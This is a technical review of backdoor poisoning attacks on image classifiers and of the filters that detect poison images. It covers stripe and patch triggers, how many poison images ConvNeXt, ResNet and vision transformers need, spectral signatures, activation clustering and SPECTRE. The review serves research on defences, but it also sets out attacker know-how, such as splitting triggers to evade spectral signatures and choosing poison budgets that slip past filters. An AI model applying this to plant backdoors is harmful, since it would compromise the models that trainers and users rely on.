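Rao and colleagues did not test stripes. Vertical stripes with six waves across a 32-pixel image would fit neither of their frequency bands, because they have a fairly high horizontal frequency and no vertical variation. The best evidence comes from the FTrojan and checkerboard experiments, in which fine patterns needed much less poison or strength than coarse ones.

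The frequency account fits well with the kernel formula. The remainder *u* leaves out whatever the clean images can reproduce, and they reproduce gradual changes in brightness far better than fine check patterns. Peinemann and colleagues cite a proof for normally distributed data that, like Flynn and colleagues' result, favours the direction in which the data vary least.

Seddik and Seddik appear to disagree, since they write that a trigger is cheaper in a direction in which the data vary a lot. But their own formula implies the opposite. The required strength is proportional to

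$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}}$$

where *v* is now the trigger's direction and Σ describes how the data vary. This is smallest where the variance is smallest.

### Where kernel theory departs from real networks

A kernel computed once can't describe a network that learns a new trigger detector during training. Seddik and Seddik isolate this effect in a model with one trainable feature, which responds to the square of its input.

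A feature that points in a fixed random direction barely responds to the trigger. For an input with 3,072 values, its overlap with the trigger is typically about 2% of the maximum. The overlap reached 60% to 95% when gradient descent trained the feature. With a trained feature, the effect of a weak trigger grows with the fourth power of its strength, compared with the square in a model with fixed features. On data modelled on MNIST, with 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without.

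Kernel theory therefore underestimates how easily a network learns an ordinary trigger. However, Hayase and Oh's kernel greatly overestimated the success of a single optimised image, probably because the optimiser had tuned the image to that kernel, including features of the kernel that the network didn't share. Seddik and Seddik's triggers were not tuned to either model.

Poison images optimised from random noise also fooled the kernel but mostly failed against a trained network. Poison images apparently have to stay close to real photographs to fool a trained network.

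Cinà and colleagues had a similar problem with influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training image from the finished model's gradients. Their measure of how fast a model learns a backdoor worked well for simple classifiers but was unstable for deep networks. They replaced it with an estimate based on retraining with a small weight on the poison images. For ResNets on Imagenette, this estimate was always between 0.995 and 1 at the smallest weight, while the attack success rate ranged from 42% to 95%.

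## How architecture and dataset change the success of each trigger

Architectures differ considerably in their first layers, which determine how much of a trigger's pattern one filter can cover and what happens when the pattern moves.

### The first layers

In a wide residual network for CIFAR images, the first layer slides 3 × 3 pixel filters across the image one pixel at a time (a stride of 1). Wherever a 3 × 3 patch lies, one filter position covers it exactly. If the patch moves by a pixel, the response moves with it and otherwise stays the same. Later layers also use 3 × 3 filters, and each layer widens the area of the image that affects a single output value, to 5 × 5 pixels after two layers and 7 × 7 after three. The network that Hayase and Oh attacked has five times as many filters in most layers as the basic design, but the filters are no larger.

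ConvNeXt's first layer, the stem, cuts the image into non-overlapping blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes a 56 × 56 grid. The next layer slides 7 × 7 filters over this grid, each covering 28 × 28 pixels of the original image at a time. The filters are depthwise, meaning that each works on a single channel, and separate layers then mix the channels.

A 3 × 3 patch fits inside a single cell of the stem in only about a quarter of its possible positions. In the rest, it is split across two or four cells. Moving the patch by one pixel changes the pattern inside the cells, and only a move of four pixels produces the same response in the next cell.

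A vision transformer divides an image into square tiles. The common version ViT-B-16 splits a 224 × 224 image into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each tile into a token, a list of numbers, and adds information about the tile's position. Attention layers connect all the tokens, so opposite corners of the image can interact from the first such layer. An extra token, the class token, gathers the information that the network uses to classify the image.

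| Network and image size | First layer | Grid after the early layers | What combines positions next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, 32 × 32 | 3 × 3 filters at every pixel | 32 × 32 | 3 × 3 filters |
| ResNet-18, 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 filters at every second pixel, then pooling | 56 × 56 | 3 × 3 filters |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, 224 × 224 | 4 × 4 blocks | 56 × 56 | 7 × 7 depthwise filters |
| ViT-B-16, 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 blocks | 14 × 14 | Attention between all tokens |

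### Stripes in each network

A CIFAR image with *f* = 8 stripes, enlarged sevenfold to 224 pixels, has 8 full waves across it, each 28 pixels long. Each wave spans seven ConvNeXt stem cells, so a single 7 × 7 depthwise filter covers exactly one wave. Each cell spans only a seventh of a wave, so averaging over the cell would keep about 97% of the wave's amplitude. The stem can therefore pass the stripes on almost intact, as differences in brightness between cells.

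On the original CIFAR image, the wave has a period of 4 pixels, and a 3 × 3 filter spans three quarters of a period. On the enlarged image used by ViT-B-16, each token spans only four sevenths of a period, so neighbouring tokens contain different parts of the wave and the sequence repeats every seven tokens.

These are calculations from the layer sizes, not experimental findings. They suggest that ConvNeXt could detect such stripes very early. But a 3 × 3 filter can also detect stripes by comparing neighbouring columns, and the calculations don't predict how many poison images either network would need.

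### ConvNeXt with a handful of poison images

Hayase and Oh tested the periodic trigger on ConvNeXt-tiny, which has about 28 million weights, with slot machines as the source class and Australian terriers as the target class. They fine-tuned the pretrained version on these two classes. The table gives attack success rates for randomly chosen striped images and for images optimised with the neural tangent kernel. A dash means they report no result.

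| Poison images | From scratch, random | From scratch, optimised | Pretrained, random | Pretrained, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 46% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | – | 16% | 60% |
| 10 | 94% | – | 74% | 96% |
| 30 | 96% | – | 92% | 100% |
| 100 | – | – | 100% | – |

Hayase and Oh call the network trained from scratch surprisingly vulnerable. A single random image raised the success rate from 10% to 46%, although their text gives the second figure as 50%. With only 50 test images, the 95% confidence interval for 46% is about 33% to 60%, clearly above the interval for the zero-poison rate.

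The interval accounts only for the small number of test images. With one poison image, the result may also depend heavily on which slot machine image the attacker happened to pick and on the network's random starting weights. The 100% success rate for one optimised image has the same weakness. All 50 test images changed class, which puts the lower end of the interval at about 93%, but another training run could give a different result.

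Pretraining made the attack harder when there were few poison images. One image had no effect, even when optimised, and three random images changed the class of only 8 slot machines out of 50. Optimisation helped most with three images, raising the success rate from 16% to 60%. With 30 images, the pretrained network was almost as easy to attack as the one without pretraining.

The difference has two plausible explanations. First, both classes belong to ImageNet, so the pretrained network could probably tell slot machines from terriers before fine-tuning. Its clean accuracy was at least 99%, while the network trained from scratch is known only to have stayed above 90%. Second, a network that still has to learn the classes changes its features a great deal, and it can learn the stripes at the same time.

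The other reason is that fine-tuning may have changed only the last layer of the network. Hayase and Oh say they fine-tuned as Saha and colleagues did, and Saha's team trained only that layer. If Hayase and Oh also froze the rest, the network could not develop a new stripe detector and had to rely on how its existing features responded to stripes. Seddik and Seddik's theory and the 2023 patch experiments by Abad and colleagues both suggest that this would make a backdoor harder to plant.

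### Why this doesn't rank the two architectures

Ten random striped images gave 94% success on the ConvNeXt trained from scratch and 21.3% on the wide residual network. The architecture may not explain this gap, because almost everything else differed too. The ConvNeXt images were 224 × 224 photographs of a different pair of classes. ConvNeXt's clean training set had at most about 2,600 images, compared with 8,000 for the wide residual network, so ten poison images were at least about 0.4% of it instead of 0.125%.

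The networks also differed in ways unrelated to filter size. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each image separately, while Hayase and Oh removed normalisation from the wide residual network. ConvNeXt also has nearly three times as many weights, and training it from scratch on so few photographs may leave it with poor features for the real classes. Those features would then do little to offset the stripes' effect on the prediction.

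Hayase and Oh's October 2022 paper also has no ConvNeXt test with a patch, so it is unclear whether the advantage of stripes over patches at small budgets on the wide residual network carries over to ConvNeXt. Settling this would require training both networks on the same images, with both triggers and several random seeds. Isolating the effect of width would require changing only the number of channels, which their experiments did not do.

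### Moving a patch

*PASTA* tests how far a patch can move from its training position and still work. It averages the attack success rate over all test positions and calls the result the trigger radiating effect.

The first test used CIFAR-10 and a small network with three convolutional layers and two dense layers. A 3 × 3 pattern placed in the top-left corner or the centre during training worked well when tested in the same position. Its average success rate over all 900 possible positions was about 10%, which is also the target class's share of CIFAR-10, so the patch may have had no effect in most positions. The result was the same whether the pattern replaced the pixels or was added faintly to them.

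The second test used a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet and a 16 × 16 pattern that exactly filled one token. When the pattern was in the centre during training, its average success rate over all 196 token positions was 99.30% if it replaced the pixels and 79.76% if a fainter version was added to them. The trigger worked much less well in the four corners than elsewhere. When the faint pattern was in the top-left corner during training, it worked well only in the same row and column. As the norm of the added pattern rose from 0.5 to 4, the average success rate rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

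*PASTA* attributes the difference between the networks to self-attention, but the two tests are not closely matched. The patch moved one pixel at a time in the convolutional network and by whole tokens in the transformer. In the transformer it therefore always filled exactly one token, so the first layer's output for it changed only in the position information. The test included no moves that would have split the patch between two tokens, such as a sideways move of eight pixels. The datasets, pretraining and trigger sizes also differed.

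The small network is also at a disadvantage because its dense layer has separate weights for each position in the image, so a patch in a new place reaches weights that were not trained to detect it. ResNet-18 is a better comparison because it averages over all positions before it classifies. *PASTA* tested an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with a 3 × 3 and a 9 × 9 patch in the top-left corner. Success fell sharply as the patch moved away from the corner, averaging 5.04% for the 3 × 3 patch and 7.52% for the 9 × 9 patch.

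Even this result may depend partly on the patch being in the corner. A convolutional network pads the image with zeros, so a corner patch has different surroundings from a patch anywhere else, and the network may learn the patch and the border together. A patch trained in the centre might work better when moved to other positions.

Elsewhere in the same paper, transformers didn't always respond to a patch in new places. A plain patch the size of one token succeeded on 99.93% of ImageNet images in its training position, but averaged 1.17% over all 196 positions (about 0.7% without the training position). The averages on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet were between 11% and 15%.

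BadViT, an earlier attack, computes a patch that attracts as much of the transformer's attention as possible, and its success rate averaged at least 99.8% on all four datasets. The patch's pattern must make a large difference, because on the ten-class subset the plain patch and the BadViT patch changed the image by almost the same amount (norms of 42.15 and 42.05), yet success averaged 14.27% with the plain patch and 100% with BadViT's.

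An attacker can also widen the area where the trigger works during training. Placing the faint pattern in one of two positions in each poison image raised the average success rate by about 10 points, to roughly 90%. Using two opposite corners averaged 68.82%, which was worse than a single central position. The full PASTA attack uses nine positions. Each of the five inner ones gets a sixth of the poison images, and the four corners share the remaining sixth. The attacker then alternates between adjusting the pattern and training the network. The full attack averaged between 97.70% and 99.99% on the four datasets, with changes that are very hard to see. It requires control of training, but an attacker who only contributes data could still vary the position.

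### How a transformer processes the trigger

*PASTA* cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues (2023) that transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to patches that fill one token. Some triggers are still hard to plant in transformers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B-16 networks from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that supplies backdoored models. With 1% poisoning, attacks on some of these networks succeeded only about 40% to 70% of the time. A low-frequency trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time in every available transformer, so the team left that attack out.

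On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 poison images, ten times as many as Yang and colleagues needed for an opaque 3 × 3 patch on a ResNet-18. But the transformer figures come from a mix of attacks, some much harder to learn than a patch, so they don't show that transformers resist patches. The low-frequency trigger's failure is consistent with evidence from convolutional networks that smooth patterns are harder to plant than fine ones. Enlarging CIFAR images for a transformer makes such a pattern even smoother.

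Karayalçin and colleagues wanted to know where in the network the trigger takes effect. They took clean images *x*, added the trigger, and averaged the change in the activations *h* at layer *l* over *n* images:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(h^l(T(x)) - h^l(x)\big)$$

If the backdoor direction *r* represents the trigger, adding it to the activations of a clean image should activate the backdoor without any change to the pixels. In 33 networks with a working backdoor, adding *r* to all tokens moved 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and adding it to the class token alone moved 67.6%. Subtracting *r* from the activations of triggered images was less effective. It restored the correct class for 53.8% of images when applied to all tokens and 21.3% when applied to the class token alone.

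A stronger test removes the direction from the weights. With *r* scaled to length 1, the team replaced each weight matrix *W* that writes to the network's running representation of the image:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W$$

After this change, no layer can move the representation along the direction *r*. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Every attack except the blended-image attack on CIFAR-100 fell below 5%. This is good evidence that a single direction carries most backdoors in these networks. Finding that direction requires knowing the trigger, so the team doesn't present the change as a defence.

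The direction *r* also shows how the information moves. For patches and blended images, adding *r* to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. This is not very surprising, because the first layer of a transformer is linear, so adding *r* there is equivalent to adding the trigger's average pixel change to the image.

The class token is more informative. Adding *r* to it had almost no effect in the early layers, but the effect then rose sharply over two or three layers. The attack determined which layers these were. For SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets tested. The network apparently first detects pieces of the trigger in separate tokens, then gathers them.

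The team also fine-tuned two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning. With a patch trigger, adding *r* to all tokens again worked from the earliest layers, and in DeiT-S the class token mattered only in the last few layers. Five passes through the data were enough to plant the patch backdoor, compared with 20 for warping.

None of these triggers is a sine wave, but the closest is the blended image, a fixed pattern that covers the whole picture. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that each token holds a different piece of this pattern, so the network must learn to detect different features in different places. The same should apply to the eight-wave stripes, which put seven different parts of the wave into successive tokens. A patch inside a single token gives the network only one piece to learn. But every striped poison image contains many examples of each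 piece, so this reasoning doesn't show which trigger a transformer learns from fewer images.

### One patch in three image encoders

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison of architectures. It uses the same datasets and patch size (22 × 22 pixels, about 1% of the image) on three versions of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. Their image encoders are ViT-B-32, with 32-pixel tokens; the larger ViT-L-14, with 14-pixel tokens; and ConvNeXt.

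However, these rates measure the attack after model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several fine-tuned copies of the same network. One copy had a backdoor and nine were clean, and each contributed a tenth of the change in weights from fine-tuning. The rates show how well a backdoor survives merging, so they can't be compared with rates from ordinary poisoning.

The team tried a fixed patch and a patch optimised against the pretrained network. They also strengthened each attack by combining five backdoors. For each backdoor, they subtracted the weights of a clean copy from those of a backdoored copy. They added the five differences and kept only the weights where all five had the same sign.

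| Attack | Dataset | ViT-B-32 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Fixed patch | ImageNet-100 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Optimised patch | CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Optimised patch | ImageNet-100 | 84.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed patch, five combined | CIFAR-100 | 12.2% | 100% | 17.1% |
| Fixed patch, five combined | ImageNet-100 | 29.5% | 99.5% | 81.9% |
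| Optimised patch, five combined | CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 100% | 32.2% |
| Optimised patch, five combined | ImageNet-100 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 94.1% |

The ranking of encoders by vulnerability depends on the attack. ViT-B-32 was by far the most vulnerable to a single optimised patch but the least vulnerable to five combined fixed patches, which almost always succeeded against ConvNeXt.

Part of the optimised patch's success on ViT-B-32 may not be due to the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues found that such patches exploit weaknesses in the pretrained network and can have a high zero-poison rate, meaning that they often work even when every merged copy is clean. The fixed patch had no effect on clean copies, so its rows are better evidence about backdoors.

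Pawlak and colleagues suspect that ViT-L-14 resisted the optimised patch because the patch is larger than one of its tokens. In the bottom-right corner, a 22 × 22 patch fits inside one 32-pixel token but spreads over four 14-pixel ones. The explanation is plausible for transformers, but ViT-L-14 is also much larger and more accurate, and the team did not test it with a patch that fits inside one token. Spreading a patch over many blocks also does not always protect a network. The same patch spans 36 of ConvNeXt's 4-pixel stem cells, if ConvNeXt has its standard stem, and the combined attacks worked best there.

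### Small triggers on larger images

One report seems to conflict with the ease of attacking ConvNeXt. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) planted many kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10 but could use only a patch on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. They write that their ResNet-34 could not learn the other "relatively simple and small" triggers on these more complicated datasets. Even the patch had to be larger, increasing from 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR to 6 × 6 on Tiny ImageNet and 21 × 21 on Imagenette.

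The patches used on different datasets vary in pixel size but cover roughly the same share of the image. A 6 × 6 patch covers 0.88% of a Tiny ImageNet image, the same share as a 3 × 3 patch on a CIFAR image. On the 256 × 256 images that Li and Xiang's team used for Imagenette, a 21 × 21 patch covers 0.67%. These experiments therefore don't show that a patch needs to cover a larger share of the image on harder datasets.

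The L2 norm of sine-wave stripes with an amplitude of 6 rises from about 235 on a CIFAR image to about 1,650 on a 224 × 224 image, while the norm of a 3 × 3 patch stays the same. An attacker who keeps the same settings on larger photographs therefore weakens the patch relative to the image, but not the stripes.

This removes much of the conflict with Hayase and Oh's result, because they used stripes, while the triggers that Li and Xiang's team describe as failing were small or faint. The team also planted a sine wave in CIFAR-10, but they don't list it among the failures on larger images. The tasks differed too. Hayase and Oh's network only had to misclassify images from one class as another, while the ResNet-34 had to misclassify images from nine classes on Imagenette and 199 on Tiny ImageNet as a single target class.

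The number of classes seems to matter even when the image size doesn't change. Li and Xiang's team trained a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a similar number of poison images for most triggers (900 and 990). A faint chessboard with an amplitude of 2 worked on CIFAR-10 but needed an amplitude of 6 on CIFAR-100. Changing a single pixel and warping the image both worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, although warping had needed 8,100 poison images even on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so the extra difficulty could come from having more classes or fewer examples of each.

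The failures also depend on the poison budget and on how the attacker plants the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, Li and Xiang's team poisoned ten images per source class, or about 2% of the training set. Yang, Miller and Kesidis later planted the four-pixel trigger and the faint patch on 40 of the dataset's classes with 5% to 10% poisoning. Tajalli and colleagues planted warping on all 200 classes with only 0.3% poisoning. Small and faint triggers can therefore work on Tiny ImageNet. The 2023 report doesn't give success rates for the triggers that failed on Imagenette, so it isn't clear whether they had no effect or fell short of what the team needed.

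## Detecting poison images in the training set

A trainer who doubts the source of a dataset can try to find the poison images and delete them. Most filters follow the same procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Run every training image through it and record the image's representation at one of the later layers.
3. Group the representations by label, and score each one by how much it differs from the rest of its group.
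4. Delete the images with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the images that remain.

All the poison images carry the target label, so grouping the training set by label puts them in the same group. If 250 striped trucks in the full CIFAR-10 training set are labelled "deer", the "deer" group contains 5,000 deer and 250 trucks.

The initial training run is necessary because the pixels alone give too weak a signal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, scored the raw images and could not detect the poison, because photographs within a class vary so much. A backdoored network amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger determines the label of the poison images.

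### Spectral signatures

Tran and Li's team look for the direction in which a class's representations vary most, called the top principal direction. If the poison images lie far enough from the clean ones, they stretch the class along the line between the two groups, and the top principal direction roughly follows that line. With *r*ᵢ for the representation of image *i*, *r̄* for the class average and *v* for the top principal direction, the score is

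$$\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The trainer estimates the largest number of poison images a class could contain and deletes 1.5 times that many images. Since the target class is unknown, the trainer does this for every class.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a residual network. The triggers were a single pixel or a small X or L, in various colours and positions. With 250 poison images in the training set, the attacks succeeded on 74% to 99.8% of triggered test images. The filter left at most 57 of the 250 poison images, and usually few or none. After retraining, the success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poison images in every test.

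Cats and dogs were also merged into a single "pets" class to test whether a more varied class would hide the poison. The filter still removed every poisoned car image from that class.

A proof in the same paper gives a condition under which the method works. Let *D* be the distance between the average clean and average poison representation, σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε the share of poison images in the class. The filter can separate the groups if

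$$D^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5,000 clean images, the condition requires a distance *D* of at least 8σ for 500 poison images, 11σ for 250, 32σ for 30, and 55σ for ten. The filter can work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the formula shows why small numbers of poison images are hard to detect. A second weakness is that σ² must be at least as large as the variance of the clean images in the direction where they vary most, even if the poison differs from them in another direction.

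### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the observation that a network labels a real deer and a truck with a striped trigger "deer" for different reasons. The network recognises the features of a deer in the first image, and the features of a truck plus the trigger in the second. For each class, the method reduces the network's representations of the images to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving.

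The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The trainer therefore needs another rule to decide whether one of them is poison. A common rule is to suspect the smaller one, assuming that less than half of the class is poisoned.

A small group of poison images is also hard for k-means to isolate. The algorithm is designed to minimise the squared distances between points and their centres. If the clean representations follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s* in their widest direction, cutting them in half along that direction reduces the average squared distance by about 0.64*s*². Isolating a poison group that makes up a share ε of the images, at distance *D* from the clean ones, reduces it by ε(1 − ε)*D*². With 250 poison images among 5,000 clean ones, isolating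 the poison is better only if *D* is more than about 3.7*s*. With ten poison images, *D* must be more than about 18*s*.

### Why whitening reveals a hidden signature

Suppose each representation has only two coordinates. Clean deer images have a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The 250 poison images have the same standard deviations, but they average 6 in the second coordinate, while the clean images average 0.

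| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of clean images | 0 | 0 |
| Average of poison images | 0 | 6 |
| Variance of all images together | 100 | 2.6 |
| The same variance after whitening | 1 | 2.6 |

The top principal direction is the first coordinate, in which clean and poison images look the same. Spectral signatures would therefore delete 375 of the 5,250 images almost at random, including about 18 of the 250 poison images.

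Whitening rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Here it divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The second coordinate then has the larger variance, and the poison images stand out because they lie six standard deviations from the average clean image.

Whitening requires the spread of the clean images, but the trainer doesn't know which images are clean. Using the spread of all 5,250 images instead would make both variances equal to 1, so neither direction would stand out. The distance between the average clean and poison images would also shrink from 6 to 3.7.

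### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with robust statistics, methods for estimating the average and spread of data when a small part of it is corrupt. Its filter has four steps before the deletion.

The filter first reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only the top *k* principal directions. Each representation has 4,096 values, so the covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together, has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images, too few to estimate that many entries.

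No single value of *k* works for every attack. With 500 poison images of one kind, the filter needed *k* to be at most 55, while with 31 images of another kind it needed *k* to be at least 85. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score over the class. This method removed 98.2% of the poison images on average, compared with 98.6% for the best value of *k* in each case. A fixed *k* of 100 removed 86.8% on average and only 4% in the worst case.

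Next, the filter estimates the average μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean images. It repeatedly looks for combinations of coordinates in which the data have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, deletes the images responsible, and recalculates. The third step whitens every representation *h*:

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$$

The last step scores the whitened representations. A trainer could use only the top principal direction, or could use the total distance from the centre, which counts every direction equally. The quantum entropy score is a compromise between them:

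$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened images, *I* is the identity matrix and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. At α = 0 every direction has the same weight, and as α grows the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues always use α = 4, which gives the second coordinate in the two-coordinate example about 55 times the weight of the first.

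The quantum entropy score helps because it is a compromise between the top direction alone and total distance, neither of which is reliable. With 500 single-pixel poison images, the top direction left 118 in the training set, total distance left three, and the quantum entropy score left none. With 62 poison images and a trigger split over three pixels, total distance left 22 and the other two scores left five each.

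### Pixels and stripes

Hayase and Kong's team compared the three filters on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. The pixel trigger recolours one pixel, and the periodic trigger adds stripes with an amplitude of 6 and eight waves across the image. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with the number of poison images removed in brackets.

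| Trigger | Poison images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% (471) | 82.0% (375) | 0.0% (500) |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% (103) | 90.4% (54) | 0.1% (249) |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% (0) | 84.2% (11) | 0.0% (122) |
| Pixel | 62 | 33.1% | 51.9% (0) | 29.7% (2) | 0.0% (59) |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% (19) | 98.7% (151) | 0.4% (493) |
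| Stripes | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% (2) | 93.3% (40) | 0.1% (249) |
| Stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% (0) | 88.9% (16) | 0.0% (123) |
| Stripes | 62 | 74.4% | 76.4% (0) | 72.2% (4) | 0.1% (62) |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in every row, and clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. Activation clustering did poorly even though the researchers specified which of its two clusters contained more poison.

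Spectral signatures worked only against 500 images with the pixel trigger. Against 500 striped images, the filter did worse than random deletion. It deleted 750 of the 5,500 images in the class and caught 19 poison images, while deleting 750 at random would have caught about 68. Along the top principal direction, the striped images must have been closer to the middle of the class than most deer were, as in the two-coordinate example.

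Whitening helps most with stripes. With 500 striped images, SPECTRE removed 19 without whitening, 421 when whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and 493 with the robust estimate. With 125 striped images, it removed none without whitening and 67 with the ordinary covariance.

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) gives similar evidence for another frequency-based trigger. With a DenseNet-121 and 0.4% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 6% of the poison images and 7.3% of the clean ones.

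Some differences in the main table are probably due to chance. With 125 pixel-trigger poison images, the attack's success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after filtering with spectral signatures. The filter deleted only clean images, which increased the poison's share of the class from 2.4% to 2.5%. Hayase and colleagues trained one network for each result, so the rise more likely comes from variation between training runs than from the filter.

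How well spectral signatures work also depends on the pair of classes. When Hayase and Kong's team repeated the pixel attack on nine other pairs, the filter removed between 195 and 491 of 500 poison images. This may explain why Tran and colleagues, who used different pairs, had better results with 250 poison images.

### Triggers split into parts

An attacker can weaken the signature by splitting the trigger. In a three-pixel attack, each poison image carries one of three pixels, and the attacker adds all three to the test image. The poison images form several small groups, each differing from clean images in its own direction, so no single direction contains the whole signature. An attacker can split stripes the same way, putting vertical stripes on some poison images, horizontal stripes on others, and both on the test image.

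| Trigger | Poison images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Two sets of stripes | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| Two pixels | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Two sets of stripes | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

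Splitting the pixel trigger defeats spectral signatures even with 500 images. Splitting the stripe trigger gives the attacker no advantage, because spectral signatures already failed against unsplit stripes.

Splitting lowers the attack's success rate when there are few poison images, since each part appears less often in training. With 62 images and no filter, the success rate fell from 33.1% for one pixel to 1.7% for two and 1.0% for three. For stripes, it fell from 74.4% to 35.9%.

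SPECTRE's near-perfect record in the table comes from one pair of classes. On the nine other pairs, it removed at least 94% of the poison images when the trigger was a single pixel, but it sometimes failed when the trigger was three pixels. With 125 poison images meant to get deer classified as cars, it removed none, and the attack succeeded on 34.6% of triggered images. With 125 meant to get dogs classified as cats, it removed one, and the attack succeeded on 66.8%. With 500 meant to get aeroplanes classified as trucks, it removed 374, but the remaining 126 were enough for the attack to succeed on 57.6%.

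Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poison representations before the layer they examined. They did not try stripes on other class pairs, so it is unknown whether SPECTRE's success against stripes depends as much on the classes.

### Correctly labelled poison

Poison images with correct labels can still have unusual representations. Hayase and Kong's team tested two versions of Turner and colleagues' attack, one using adversarial perturbations and one blending in an image of another class. The table shows how many poison images each filter removed.

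| Method | Poison images | Success without a filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Perturbation | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Perturbation | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Blending | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Blending | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| Blending | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

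Spectral signatures caught all the perturbed images when the attacker used 250, but only one when the attacker used 125. The attack's success rate fell by only nine points, so an attacker who expects this filter would do better with fewer images. SPECTRE caught every poison image in the table, so removing the images it flagged would leave a clean training set, with no need to retrain and measure.

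### Knowing how much poison to expect

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both need an estimate of the number of poison images. Hayase and colleagues gave their filter the true number, which a real trainer wouldn't know. An underestimate leaves poison in the data. In three of their tests, deleting more images than there were poison ones hardly changed how much poison SPECTRE caught, so the main harm of overestimating is the loss of clean images. However, those tests varied only the number of deletions, not the expected poison fraction, which SPECTRE also uses in its robust estimation.

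Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested the filters on CIFAR-10 training data that contained no poison. Spectral signatures deleted 15% of the images and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE deleted 1.5% and lowered it to 91.6%.

SPECTRE deletes fewer images partly because it first guesses the target class, choosing the class with the highest average outlier score. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, the guess was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

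### Having enough images per class

SPECTRE's robust estimation has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee requires normally distributed data and on the order of *k*²/ε² images. With *k* = 50 dimensions and ε = 5% poison, that is about a million images per class, ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so the guarantee doesn't explain the method's experimental success there. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* offers what it calls the first theoretical justification for this kind of filter, also in a simplified setting.

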